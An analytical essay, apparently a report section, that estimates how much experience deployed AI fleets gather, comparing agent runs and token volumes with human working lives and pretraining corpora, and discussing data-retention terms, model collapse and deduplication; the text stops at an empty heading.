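Work use of ChatGPT is more common among educated people in highly paid professions. The fleet therefore has the least experience of jobs that people do mainly with their hands or in person, such as roofing, cooking, cleaning and bedside care. A plumber may ask what a boiler's error code means, but the conversation usually ends before the repair begins. The fleet's experience is also incomplete in jobs where computers can do much of the work. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of the jobs most exposed to automation, such as data entry and bookkeeping. Workers in these jobs used AI on three times as many of the tasks it could help with as workers in less exposed jobs did, but still used only a fraction of its potential.

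### Converting episodes into working hours

There are two ways to convert episodes into hours so that they can be compared with a human career. The human-time method uses the time a person would need for the same task, while the run-time method uses the time the agent spent on it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why a program drops the leading zeros from invoice numbers. An experienced programmer would need an hour to find and fix the fault and test the result. The agent takes four turns. Latent Space quotes an Anthropic study in which the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, so four turns take about three minutes. The run therefore counts as 60 minutes of experience under the human-time method and about three under the run-time method. If all 50 million daily runs were like this one, the totals would be as follows.

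| Method | One run | 50 million runs | Eight-hour working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | 60 minutes | 50 million hours | 6.25 million |
| Run time | 3 minutes | 2.5 million hours | about 310,000 |

A working life of 40 years, at 2,000 hours a year, is 80,000 hours. One day of runs would equal 625 working lives if measured by the time humans would need to do the same tasks, and about 31 if measured by how long the runs took.

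Most of the twentyfold gap comes from speed. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026) reports that the fastest service tier for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra generates 300 tokens a second, up to eight times the standard speed. That is about 13,500 words a minute, whereas Epoch AI estimates that humans think at around 380 words a minute. Moving to the faster tier can cut a task's run time to as little as an eighth without changing what the model reads, writes or finds out. Conversely, a two-hour test program adds two hours to the run time even if its result is a single word.

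The human-time method is also biased, because it credits the agent with work that the user did. In Anthropic's sample, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. For example, if the user already suspects that the program is treating invoice numbers as ordinary numbers, the agent doesn't have to work that out.

Human time is still the better measure for questions about learning, because it keeps the number of attempts comparable. A programmer who spends an hour on each fault attempts eight in a working day. An agent that spends three minutes on each attempts 160 in the same eight hours, and the run-time method would count those as one day of experience.

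The figure of one hour per run is a guess, and published figures on task length are easy to misread. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by May 2026, 70.2% of sampled individual Codex users had made at least one request that would take a person over an hour, and 25.6% had made one that would take over eight hours. A model estimated these times, and OpenAI treats them as directional rather than exact. Buteau presents the percentages as shares of tasks, but they are shares of users. Someone who makes 40 requests, only one of them long, counts towards the 70.2%, so the typical request could be far shorter than an hour. At 20 minutes each, the 50 million runs would total 17 million hours.

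Conversations add even more uncertainty. If each of the 1.5 billion daily conversations saved a person five minutes, they would add 125 million hours a day, more than twice the total for agents. At one minute each, they would add 25 million. Little of this time resembles practice at a job, since the user usually acts on the answer elsewhere.

### Epoch AI's digital workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the hardware to run 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval of 400,000 to about 300 million. The calculation starts from about 19 trillion tokens a day, a figure that combines an estimate based on OpenAI's computing power with one based on ChatGPT's message count.

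Epoch AI then divided this volume by the number of tokens in a human working day, which it estimated in two ways. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours produces about 240,000 tokens of thought, which implies 80 million workers. But GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, used between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, a working day takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and the same volume is equivalent to only 2.4 to 24 million workers. The estimate of 7 million is a median that combines both approaches.

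This figure measures capacity on tasks models can already do. Most of the tokens behind it went to ordinary ChatGPT conversations, so it doesn't mean that models were doing the jobs of 7 million workers. It is close to the 6.25 million working days in the table above only by coincidence, because that number is based on assumed runs in a different year. Epoch AI also expects digital workers to gain missing skills very quickly by pooling what they learn, but conversations about recipes and homework would contribute little to that.

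### Attempts, successes and abandoned sessions

Many agent runs fail or end without a clear result. Anthropic had a model read each session and judge whether the user had achieved the goal. A "verified success" also required firm evidence, such as passing tests or a user confirming that the work was right. About 7.7% of sessions had no clear goal. Among the rest, users with at least intermediate expertise reached verified success 28–33% of the time and at least partial success 91–92% of the time, compared with 15% and 77% for novices.

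If OpenAI's agents did about as well, around 46 million of the 50 million daily runs would have a clear goal. About 41 million would achieve at least part of it, but only about 14 million would be verified successes. An estimate of the work completed should therefore start from a number between 14 million and 41 million. All 46 million should count as experience available for learning, because a model can also learn from failed attempts.

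The end of a session is a poor sign of completion, since users may close the window because they have what they need or because they have given up. Anthropic calls a session abandoned if it ran into trouble, failed, and produced no code. By this definition, novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions and everyone else 5–7%. This leaves out users who gave up after the agent had written useless code. Anthropic also could not observe whether anyone used the code after a session ended, so the code from some verified successes may never have been used.

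## Measuring a human lifetime and a pretraining corpus in the same units

To judge whether trillions of tokens a day is a lot of experience, we need to know how many tokens a person speaks, hears and reads in a 40-year working life. Psychologists have measured fairly well how much people speak, but how much they hear and read is less certain, and some researchers think words are the wrong thing to count. Pretraining corpora are easier to measure because developers already count them in tokens, but many developers keep the totals secret.

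### How much people speak

The best evidence on daily speech comes from a registered replication, meaning that the researchers repeated an earlier study and committed to their methods before seeing the results. *Are women really (not) more talkative than men?* (Tidwell, Danvers and colleagues, 2025) pooled recordings of 2,197 people aged 10 to 94 in four countries. Each person wore a recorder that switched on briefly at intervals through the day. Transcribers counted the wearer's words, and the researchers scaled the counts up to a full waking day. For example, someone who spoke 3,200 words across 400 half-minute recordings averaged eight words per recording, or 960 an hour, which comes to 16,320 words over 17 waking hours.

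People spoke an average of 12,792 words a day, with a standard deviation of 9,154 and a range of 62 to 124,134. To reach the highest total, a person would have to talk at 122 words a minute for all 17 hours. The researchers had less than three hours of recordings per person on average, so some of the extremes are probably errors from scaling the recordings up to daily totals.

The original study, published in 2007, found a higher average of 15,959 words a day among 396 college students, most of them in Austin, Texas. Part of the difference may be a real decline. *Do women talk more than men?* (Blue, 2025) reports that the daily average fell from about 16,000 words to about 13,000 between 2005 and 2018. The senior author, Matthias Mehl, suspects that texting and social media are partly responsible. If so, people have moved some conversation onto screens, and the total amount of language they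 encounter may not have fallen.

### Adding what people hear and read

The recordings cover only the wearer's own words. The blog post *How Many Tokens Define a Human Life?* triples the replication's average to include what other people say, which gives about 38,000 words, or 51,000 tokens, of conversation a day. Over a working life this comes to

51,000 × 365 × 40 ≈ 745 million tokens.

The comparisons below use this total as the human baseline. The tripling assumes that people hear two words for every one they speak. In *How Many Words Do We Know?* (2016), Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues assume that people hear only as many words as they speak, which would lower the total to about 500 million tokens. But people talk more during their working years than in youth or old age. Tidwell and colleagues' participants aged 25 to 64 averaged about 16,900 words a day, and tripling that figure gives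 nearly a billion tokens over 40 years. The baseline could therefore be off by about a third in either direction, which makes little difference in a comparison with trillions of tokens.

Reading and broadcast media contribute more tokens. For a software engineer or similar desk worker, *How Many Tokens Define a Human Life?* adds 197,000 tokens a day from work documents, television, music, social media and leisure reading, and 133,000 from inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves. The total is 381,000 tokens a day, or 5.6 billion over 40 years.

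The media activities in this estimate take almost 13 hours a day. Conversation would take another four at an ordinary speaking rate, so the engineer must often do two things at once, such as listening to songs while reading code. Brysbaert and colleagues calculate that someone who read 300 words a minute for 16 hours a day would read 105 million words a year, which also comes to 5.6 billion tokens over 40 years. A person probably couldn't take in much more language than that, so 5.6 billion is best treated as a ceiling.

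Including inner speech makes the comparison with models fairer, because the token counts for models include their hidden reasoning. The human total also counts a song again each time it plays, so it resembles a count of processed tokens more than a count of new ones.

Childhood adds fairly little to the lifetime total. The blog Educating Silicon cites estimates that children hear 25 to 50 million words by age five, or 33 to 67 million tokens, and puts the total by age 20 at 100 to 200 million words, including reading. The amount depends heavily on the home. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that a child hears between 6 million and 60 million words by age five, and that a 20-year-old has encountered between 30 million and 400 million. If 200 million tokens is typical, a person's first 20 years would add about a quarter to the 745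 million tokens of the next 40.

### Counting hours instead

A career of 80,000 working hours is a natural unit for practice at a job. At the average rate of conversation, a person would say and hear about 240 million tokens in that time, which is a third of the baseline. An office worker who also read for 4.7 hours each working day, like the software engineer in the estimate, would add nearly a billion more tokens.

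A roofer might read almost nothing at work, so counting tokens makes her job seem to involve much less experience than the office worker's. Counting hours treats the two careers equally, at 80,000 hours each. It also gives a smaller figure for the fleet. If each of OpenAI's agent runs replaces an hour of human work, a day of runs comes to 625 working lives, whereas token counts for a large fleet give thousands.

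### What the eyes take in

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, argues that counting words leaves out most of what people learn from. In 2024 he estimated that each optic nerve has about a million fibers and that each fiber carries ten bytes a second, so the two nerves together carry 20 megabytes a second. At that rate, a four-year-old who has been awake for about 16,000 hours has received about 10^15 bytes through the eyes. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens, at two bytes per token, is 2 × 10^13 bytes, so by this measure the child has seen about 50 times as much data as a large language model.

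The comparison with a fleet of deployed models also reverses if we count bytes, as LeCun does. An adult awake for 16 hours a day would receive about 17,000 terabytes through the eyes in 40 years. At two bytes per token, Google's 107 trillion tokens a day are about 214 terabytes, roughly an eightieth of that 40-year total.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) arrive at a similar figure for the optic nerve, up to 100 megabits (about 12 megabytes) a second for each eye. But they argue that people use hardly any of it, and estimate that human behavior runs at about 10 bits a second. A fast typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's output is about 10 bits a second. Memorizing and problem solving give similar rates. One champion memorized the order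 of a shuffled deck in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits a second.

LeCun could reply that the eyes teach the brain things that never show up in deliberate actions. Zheng and Meister consider this possibility using experiments in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' brains adapted to a world where lines ran within about 20 degrees of vertical. Narrowing 180 degrees of possible directions to 40 takes log₂(180/40), or about two bits, however many hours the kittens spent looking at the stripes. The example shows that a huge visual signal can teach very little, but it concerns one simple statistic. Learning to recognize a cracked roof tile or a worried patient presumably takes many more bits. LeCun also argues that repetition in what we see is useful, because a learner that predicts its input needs regularities.

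The strongest evidence against counting raw bytes is that people blind from birth learn to talk and reason without any of the 10^15 bytes of visual data in LeCun's estimate. That much visual data therefore can't be necessary for general intelligence, though it may be necessary for particular tasks.

A less extreme way to include vision is to convert it into tokens at the rate models use. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* assumes that a second of video is worth about 30 text tokens. At that rate, forty years of waking sight would be 25 billion tokens, 34 times the conversation baseline. Google's count probably includes images and video, so this is the fairest unit for it. In this unit, a day of the fleet's processing falls to about 4,200 working lives.

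### Counting bits

Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits a second comes to 8.4 billion bits, or about one gigabyte, over 40 years of 16-hour days. At their figure of about one bit per character of English, a token of a little under four characters carries a little under four bits. The lifetime total is equivalent to about 2.2 billion tokens, which is three times the conversation baseline and well below the ceiling of 5.6 billion. The rate is rough, and Zheng and Meister list values for reading as high as 45 bits a second.

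Bits handle re-reading better than tokens do, because in information theory they measure only what the reader could not have predicted. A page that an agent reads for the fiftieth time adds almost nothing, and a web page that the model saw in pretraining adds less than an unfamiliar one. However, nobody outside a developer could measure this for a fleet without its records.

People also keep only a small part of what they take in. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* gives its main estimate in its title. If a person has encountered 200 million tokens by age 20, that is about 0.06 bits stored per token. Patel's figure of 0.075 bits per training token for Llama 3 70B is similar, but it measures the capacity of the model's weights, which have to hold facts as well as language. Neither figure supports the idea that a learner's knowledge grows in proportion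 to the amount of text it receives.

### What evolution supplied

Lifetime counts leave out whatever evolution built into the brain before birth. Frank gives this as one possible reason why people learn from so much less language than models do. Some psychologists believe that infants start with basic knowledge of objects, people and events, while others think the brain's structure only helps them acquire this knowledge quickly. In either case, comparing a child's 40 million tokens with a model's 15 trillion is unfair if it ignores what the child is born with, because only the model starts with random weights.

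It is less clear how much to add to the human side. Adding up the experience of a person's ancestors would be a mistake, because people don't inherit what their ancestors learned. Under natural selection, an ancestor's experience affects which genes are passed on only by changing how many of their children survive.

One can instead measure the information passed on in the human genome, which has about three billion bases, each worth two bits. Zheng and Meister calculate that the genome could hold at most 0.8 gigabytes of instructions for the brain, even on the generous assumption that every base controls a different feature of the brain. That is about 1.6 billion tokens. Adding them to the conversation baseline would roughly triple it and reduce Google's daily total from 143,000 working lives to about 46,000.

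But this probably understates what evolution contributed, because a short set of instructions can replace a great deal of data. The program that defines a language model's structure and training method is tiny compared with the corpus, yet a better program can let the model learn from much less text. The genome may similarly specify a very good way of learning, in which case no number of extra tokens would properly represent its contribution.

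The objection is most serious for comparisons between a corpus and a childhood, because these are about learning from scratch. It matters less for comparisons between a fleet and a career, because both counts leave out earlier preparation. A new employee starts with an evolved brain and 20 years of upbringing, and a newly deployed model starts with its pretraining.

Frank also suggests that children learn efficiently because they take part in the conversations they learn from. Deployment records are somewhat similar, since a user can correct the model and the model can ask what the user meant. Most pretraining text consists of finished documents that the model could not influence.

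### The size of pretraining corpora

The largest reported training corpora have grown more than seventyfold since 2020. Frank gives 500 billion tokens for GPT-3, which OpenAI released that year. According to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), Meta trained Llama 2 on about 1.8 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15.6 trillion. About half of the Llama 3 corpus was general knowledge, a quarter was mathematics and reasoning, and most of the rest was code. In 2025 Meta reported more than 30 trillion tokens for Llama 4, and Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models.

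*Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on the model of the same name, describes a corpus of about 12.5 trillion tokens, with material collected up to March 2026. The developers used their own tokenizer, which can combine several words into one token. The same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers they tested. The corpus is therefore about as large as Llama 3's, even though its reported token count is a fifth smaller.

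The most widely used models may have been trained on much larger corpora. Patel's range for frontier models goes up to hundreds of trillions of tokens, but outsiders can't check it. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, gives them credit even for reporting the size of a corpus to only one significant figure.

Llama 3's corpus is a convenient reference because its size, 15 trillion tokens, is public. Like most corpora, it probably contains some repetition. Educating Silicon describes FineWeb, a public collection of filtered English web pages that is the same size. Removing all duplicates from FineWeb would leave 3 to 4 trillion tokens.

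### The stock of human text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimate how much public text is available for training. In the 2024 revision of their paper, they start with Google's search index, which they put at about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. These figures give roughly 440 trillion tokens. Their simulation, which allows for uncertainty in each number, gives a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. For the whole web, including pages that search engines don't index, they estimate 3,100 trillion.

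Much of this text is too poor to use. Villalobos and colleagues believe that developers can train on 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss in performance. But a model can learn more by training on the same text several times, which they treat as increasing the supply by up to five times. After both adjustments, Epoch AI estimates the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

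The original 2022 estimate was far lower, at about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, and predicted that developers would use it all by 2024. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than collections of books and papers, which raised the estimate fivefold. Evidence on training repeatedly on the same text raised it by another factor of two to five. Epoch AI now expects developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032. Motif 3's developers used only about a twentieth of it.

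Educating Silicon gives a lower estimate of at most 100 to 200 trillion tokens of good public text in all languages. But it estimates that there is far more private text, including about 1,200 trillion tokens of stored email and 650 trillion of instant messages. Epoch AI leaves private text out because of legal obstacles and because it is split among competing companies. Deployment records are also private text and face the same legal obstacles, but a developer pooling records from its own fleet wouldn't need to get them from competitors.

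### The raw comparison

The table below uses Google's total of 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month. The lower daily figure assumes that all of Google's use resembles 50-step agent runs, which process 25.5 tokens for each new one. The middle figure is the rougher estimate of ten trillion new tokens a day.

| Quantity | Tokens | Working lives of conversation | Llama 3 corpora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood to age 5 | 40 million | 0.05 | 1/390,000 |
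| Childhood and youth to age 20 | 200 million | 0.27 | 1/78,000 |
| Working life, conversation only | 745 million | 1 | 1/21,000 |
| Working life, ceiling for all language | 5.6 billion | 7.5 | 1/2,800 |
| Motif 3 corpus, its own tokenizer | 12.5 trillion | 17,000 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3 corpus | 15.6 trillion | 21,000 | 1 |
| Effective stock of public human text | 300 trillion | 400,000 | 19 |
| Google, one day, new tokens (lower figure) | 4.2 trillion | 5,600 | 0.27 |
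| Google, one day, new tokens (middle figure) | 10 trillion | 13,000 | 0.64 |
| Google, one day, processed tokens | 107 trillion | 143,000 | 6.8 |

Google's models take three and a half hours to process as many tokens as the Llama 3 corpus contains, or a little under four days on the lower figure for new tokens. Even with the ceiling for all language as the baseline instead of conversation, a day of Google's processing equals about 19,000 working lives, and a day of new tokens equals about 750.

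Educating Silicon estimates that everyone in the world together says and writes about 150 trillion tokens a day. Google processes about 70% as many, and its new tokens, on the lower figure, come to about 3%. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens of text to the internet in 2024, or 0.5 to 1.4 trillion a day. Even on the lower figure, Google's new tokens are at least three times that.

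None of these multiples measures learning. Deployed models have frozen weights, so processing the equivalent of 6.8 Llama 3 corpora in a day does not change Google's models. *What Carries Forward?* sensibly counts only the data a developer used to build a model, not all the data it acquired. By that rule, a fleet's records would not count until the developer trained on them.

The lower figure of 4.2 trillion excludes re-reading, but it counts tokens as new if they are new to the conversation or agent run in which they appear. These include answers the model wrote and web pages it may already have learned from. If a million users ask how to boil an egg, they add a million exchanges to the total, but a model that learned from all of them would know little more about eggs than one that learned from the first.

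Converting tokens into working lives also hides how the experience is arranged. A surgeon in her thirtieth year of practice draws on the previous 29. She can try something because of a mistake she made a decade ago, then see how her patients do over the next five years. The 143,000 working lives' worth of tokens that Google's models process in a day come from short, separate conversations and runs, each starting from the same weights. Together they cover a far wider range of problems than any surgeon will meet, but few last long enough to show whether the model's advice worked.

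## How much of the record can be kept, and how much of it is new

A fleet the size of Google's might take in ten trillion new tokens a day, but its developer can learn only from the records it is allowed to keep and train on. The model itself wrote much of the text in those records, and many of them closely resemble thousands of others. Anyone estimating effective experience has to discount the raw volume for all of this, and the right discounts for a chat about dinner are very different from those for an agent run inside a bank.

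### What the terms of service allow

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all train on personal chats unless the user opts out, and on paying businesses' records only if the business agrees. The "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on by default for personal ChatGPT accounts, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that ChatGPT improves through further training on these conversations. Google's equivalent setting, Keep Activity, is also on by default for adults, but Google doesn't train on voice recordings or live video unless the user allows it.

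Anthropic used to train on chats only if the user had turned training on. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) required every user who wanted to keep using Claude to choose by October 2025 whether to allow training. In *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, Wheeler (2025) classed the new arrangement as opt-out because training goes ahead unless the user turns it off.

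For businesses, the default is the opposite. OpenAI stopped training on API data without permission in March 2023. Anthropic's *API and data retention* terms also require a customer's express permission. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* let Google learn from free API use but not from paid use. In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, Google can't learn from either.

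Retention periods vary by product. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* sets no time limit on saved chats. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* sets a default of 18 months for personal chats, which users can change. Providers usually keep API records for a month at most, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives 30 days as the standard limit.

| Service | Training by default? | How long the developer keeps records |
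|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, personal ChatGPT | Yes | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Anthropic, personal Claude | Yes, unless the user declines | Up to 5 years with training allowed, otherwise 30 days |
| Google, personal Gemini app | Yes | 18 months, or 72 hours with Keep Activity off |
| OpenAI, business accounts | No | Enterprise, education and healthcare customers decide |
| Anthropic, business accounts | No | The customer decides |
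| Google, business accounts | No | The customer decides, up to 36 months in the Gemini app |
| OpenAI, API | No | Usually up to 30 days |
| Anthropic, API | No | Usually up to 30 days |
| Google, paid API | No | A limited period, to detect misuse |

A developer with a fast-growing fleet loses little of its record to an 18-month limit. Google's token volume grew almost sevenfold in the year to May 2026. If a fleet grew steadily at that rate, the most recent 18 months would contain about 94% of all the tokens it had ever processed. A developer that wants to follow one customer's project for years, to see how early decisions turned out, would lose much more.

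The opt-outs have exceptions. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out gives an answer a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. It may also use sessions in Daybreak, a program that gives approved users access for sensitive security work, whatever the user's setting. When a Gemini user with Keep Activity off sends feedback, Google also collects up to 24 hours of earlier chats. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, opting out removes a user's old chats from future training runs but does not change models already trained on them.

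Codex has a separate setting that controls whether OpenAI may train on additional context from the environment where the agent works. That context matters for learning from agent runs because an agent's record is hard to interpret without the files the agent was changing. A developer with only the conversation can read that the agent "fixed the date format" but may be unable to tell whether the fix was right.

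A developer may also hold records that it cannot train on. Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers whose agreements with Anthropic normally require it to store nothing. According to *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it does this to detect attacks that only become visible across many requests. By default, no employee can read the conversations. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud service, the cloud company holds the retained copy instead of Anthropic.

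### Why work records are the hardest to get

Patel's case for learning from deployment depends on what happens inside organizations, and business terms protect those records. A firm pays for these terms partly because its prompts contain customer lists, unreleased products and legal disputes. It also has a competitive reason not to let the developer train on its records. Pooling appeals to the developer because every copy can use what one copy learns. But if an insurer's agents learn a better way to spot fraudulent claims and the developer adds that lesson to the shared weights, every rival insurer gets it too. In answering business customers' questions about this, Google promises not to train on their prompts outside their own organization without permission.

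A developer can try to get access to more records by offering customers free usage in return. According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, some API customers get free tokens every day on the traffic they share. In the higher usage tiers, the daily allowance is one million tokens on larger models and ten million on smaller ones. If 100,000 organizations each shared exactly that much, OpenAI would receive 1.1 trillion processed tokens a day, about 5% of its API traffic in March 2026. Customers can share more than the free amount. But Enterprise customers and those with zero data retention cannot share inputs and outputs, and OpenAI asks everyone else to leave out anything confidential, so the program selects for records that their owners don't mind losing control of.

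Some records of real work are still available. Anthropic's consumer terms cover coding sessions on personal accounts, so a freelance programmer who pays for her own subscription may contribute months of client work. AI developers also have records from their own staff's coding tools. Both sources consist mostly of software work.

The terms don't state what share of traffic is open to training or how many people opt out, but Google's published counts allow a partial estimate. Customers' API use made up about a quarter of the tokens Google processed in May 2026. If those customers were all running 50-step agents, they supplied only about 3% of the new tokens, because agents re-read so much. Excluding these customers would barely change the total of new tokens, but it would remove nine tenths of the volume that the earlier estimate assigned to agents, leaving only the use by Google's own engineers.

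Not all of the rest of Google's volume is available either. The Gemini notice covers the Gemini app and a few related products, but doesn't list the AI Overviews in Google's search results. As a rough estimate, suppose Google is allowed to train on half of its ten trillion new tokens a day. Those five trillion are still a third of a Llama 3 corpus every day, but they contain far fewer completed jobs than one would expect from the headline count.

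### Text that the model wrote itself

In a typical chat, the model writes more than the user does. *WildChat*, which Wenting Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, collects a million conversations from people who used a free chatbot in exchange for letting researchers keep the transcripts. The average user message was about 296 tokens and the average reply 441, so the model wrote about 60% of the text. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar collection from a website where visitors compare models, the models wrote about 75%. Neither figure includes hidden reasoning, which would raise the share written by current models. If Google's five trillion tokens were all chats like these, users would have written between 1.2 and 2 trillion of them.

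In agent runs, by contrast, tools can supply most of the new tokens. They returned three quarters of them in the earlier example of a 50-step run. A failed test or a customer's database contains facts that the model could not have made up, so subtracting the model's own words removes less from this kind of record.

Training a model to predict its own unfiltered output adds nothing on average. Suppose the model gives "slate" a 70% chance of being the next word and "tile" 30%. If it writes 1,000 continuations, about 700 will contain "slate". Training on them teaches the model to expect "slate" about 70% of the time, which it already did. More generally, let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives to text *x*, and let ∇ stand for the direction in which a small change of the weights raises a quantity fastest. Each sampled text pushes the weights along ∇ log *p*(*x*), which equals ∇*p*(*x*)/*p*(*x*).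 The average push over everything the model might write is

Σ *p*(*x*) × ∇*p*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) = ∇ Σ *p*(*x*) = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to one. Any particular sample will still push a little in some random direction, which does no good.

This result holds only if the model being trained is the one that wrote the text, and sees the same preceding text. If an agent answers a question after reading a 100-page manual, the developer can train the model to give that answer without the manual. The model then learns something from the answer, although the knowledge came from whoever wrote the manual. A small model can also learn a lot from a larger one's answers. A new flagship model can learn less from its weaker predecessor's chats, and may pick up the predecessor's mistakes.

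### When a model's own text does damage

In the 2024 paper *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested what happens when the process repeats. They tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles and had it generate the same amount of new text. They tuned a fresh copy of the original model on that text, and repeated this for several generations. The text got worse each time. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

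The main cause is that rare things disappear by chance. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a certain roofing technique, and each generation of the model writes 1,000 documents for the next to learn from. The probability that none of them mentions the technique is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If none does, later generations are unlikely to bring it back. Common phrases survive, so the output becomes more and more average. This loss is especially bad for pooled learning because a large fleet is best placed to find rare cases.

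Shumailov and colleagues also ran a version in which each generation trained on a random 10% of the original articles along with the generated text, and the decline was only minor. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, compares replacing the old data in each round with keeping it and adding the new text. In a simple statistical model that can be analysed exactly, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so after 20 rounds it is 20 times the error of the first fit. If the data accumulate, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first fit. The paper's experiments with language models, and with models that generate images and molecules, showed the same contrast.

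Mixing in real text may not fully solve the problem. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues argue in *Strong Model Collapse* that even 1% of generated text can limit how much a model gains from more data. Their proof concerns a regression problem in which the share of generated data stays fixed and the learner treats it like the rest of the data. A developer training on its own logs is in a better position because it knows exactly which tokens its model wrote, and can have the model read them as context without learning to imitate them. It also still has its pretraining corpus. Training on deployment records is therefore unlikely to cause outright collapse, although users do paste in text from other chatbots, which the logs would count as human writing.

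### When an outside check makes it useful

A model can learn from its own attempts when something outside the model selects among them. If an agent fixes a bug in one attempt out of eight and a test program identifies the successful attempts, training on those alone teaches the model to fix the bug more often. AlphaProof improved this way, using a proof checker.

A selected attempt carries more information when success was less likely. A success with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so if one attempt in eight succeeds, each success carries three bits. At a success rate of 99%, each success carries only about 0.015 bits, and a million successful runs on easy tasks would teach the model little. A task the model never solves produces no successes to learn from. The most useful tasks for this kind of training are those the model sometimes gets right.

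The check can be wrong. Suppose 10% of attempts are good, and a check passes 90% of good attempts and 20% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it passes 90 good ones and 180 bad ones, so two thirds of the selected examples are still bad, down from nine tenths before the check. That may be enough of an improvement. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Yunzhen Feng and colleagues trained models on generated solutions to matrix problems and generated news summaries. Performance fell when they used the text unfiltered, but even imperfect checks could prevent the decline. Most chats, however, have no test program to check them, and users rate few of them.

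### Exact and near duplicates

Exact duplicates are easy to find, because a program can compare whole messages. To find near duplicates, a program usually measures how many words or short phrases two texts share. "How long should I boil an egg" and "how long should I boil an egg for" share seven of their eight distinct words, a similarity of 0.875. "When is a soft yolk done" shares no words with either, although the answer is much the same. Matching words therefore finds copied text but undercounts repeated situations.

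Web text gives some idea of how common copying is. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Katherine Lee and colleagues found near duplicates for about 3% of the documents in C4, a large collection of web pages, and for almost 14% in a collection of news articles. One 61-word sentence appeared in C4 more than 60,000 times. Models they trained on data without the duplicates produced memorized text about a tenth as often, and reached the same or better accuracy in fewer training steps.

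Chat collections need similar cleaning. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, prepared seven public datasets by removing duplicates and boilerplate prompts, which many users had sent from the same template. One of the datasets, a 4.8-million-conversation release of WildChat, contains another, the original release of one million, so adding up the published sizes would count those million conversations twice.

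They then tested how similar the datasets were by having a simple classifier predict which dataset each conversation came from, using only the users' messages. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. The differences remained when the researchers selected conversations with the same mix of topics, purposes, lengths and types of follow-up. In comparisons of two datasets at a time, matching lowered accuracy by only three to six percentage points.

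An estimator therefore can't use WildChat's duplication rate for ChatGPT or Gemini. WildChat's users chose a free research service, and earlier work cited by Suh and Chang found them more engaged than users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. A million more conversations from one service may also add less than a smaller number from another. When Suh and Chang trained models to imitate users, the models did worse on conversations from another dataset, and the drop was larger when the classifier could more easily tell the two datasets apart.

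### Training on repeated data

Some repetition does no harm. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained models on the same text several times over. Up to about four passes, repeated text was almost as good as new text. After that the benefit faded, and they fitted it with the formula

effective data = *U* × (1 + *R*\* × (1 − *e*^(−*R*/*R*\*))),

where *U* is the amount of unique text, *R* is the number of passes after the first, and *R*\* is a constant of about 15. Four passes are worth about 3.7 times the unique text. A hundred passes are worth about 16 times, and further passes add practically nothing.

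The formula assumes that the developer repeats everything equally often, whereas a fleet's records repeat some things a million times and others never. Uneven repetition can harm a model. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Danny Hernandez and colleagues repeated 0.1% of a training set 100 times, so that it filled a tenth of the training run, and the rest was unique. A model with 800 million weights then performed about as well as one half its size. The researchers suspected that the model was using much of its capacity to memorize the repeated text.

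A developer can avoid this by removing duplicates before training, but it should not remove too many. If 500 agents get the same repair request and 60 succeed, the 500 records show which approaches work. Reinforcement learning depends on such repetition. Repeated requests also show what users need most. The developer should count the egg question as one situation that occurred a million times, and separately count the different attempts and results.

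### A limit on correlated experience

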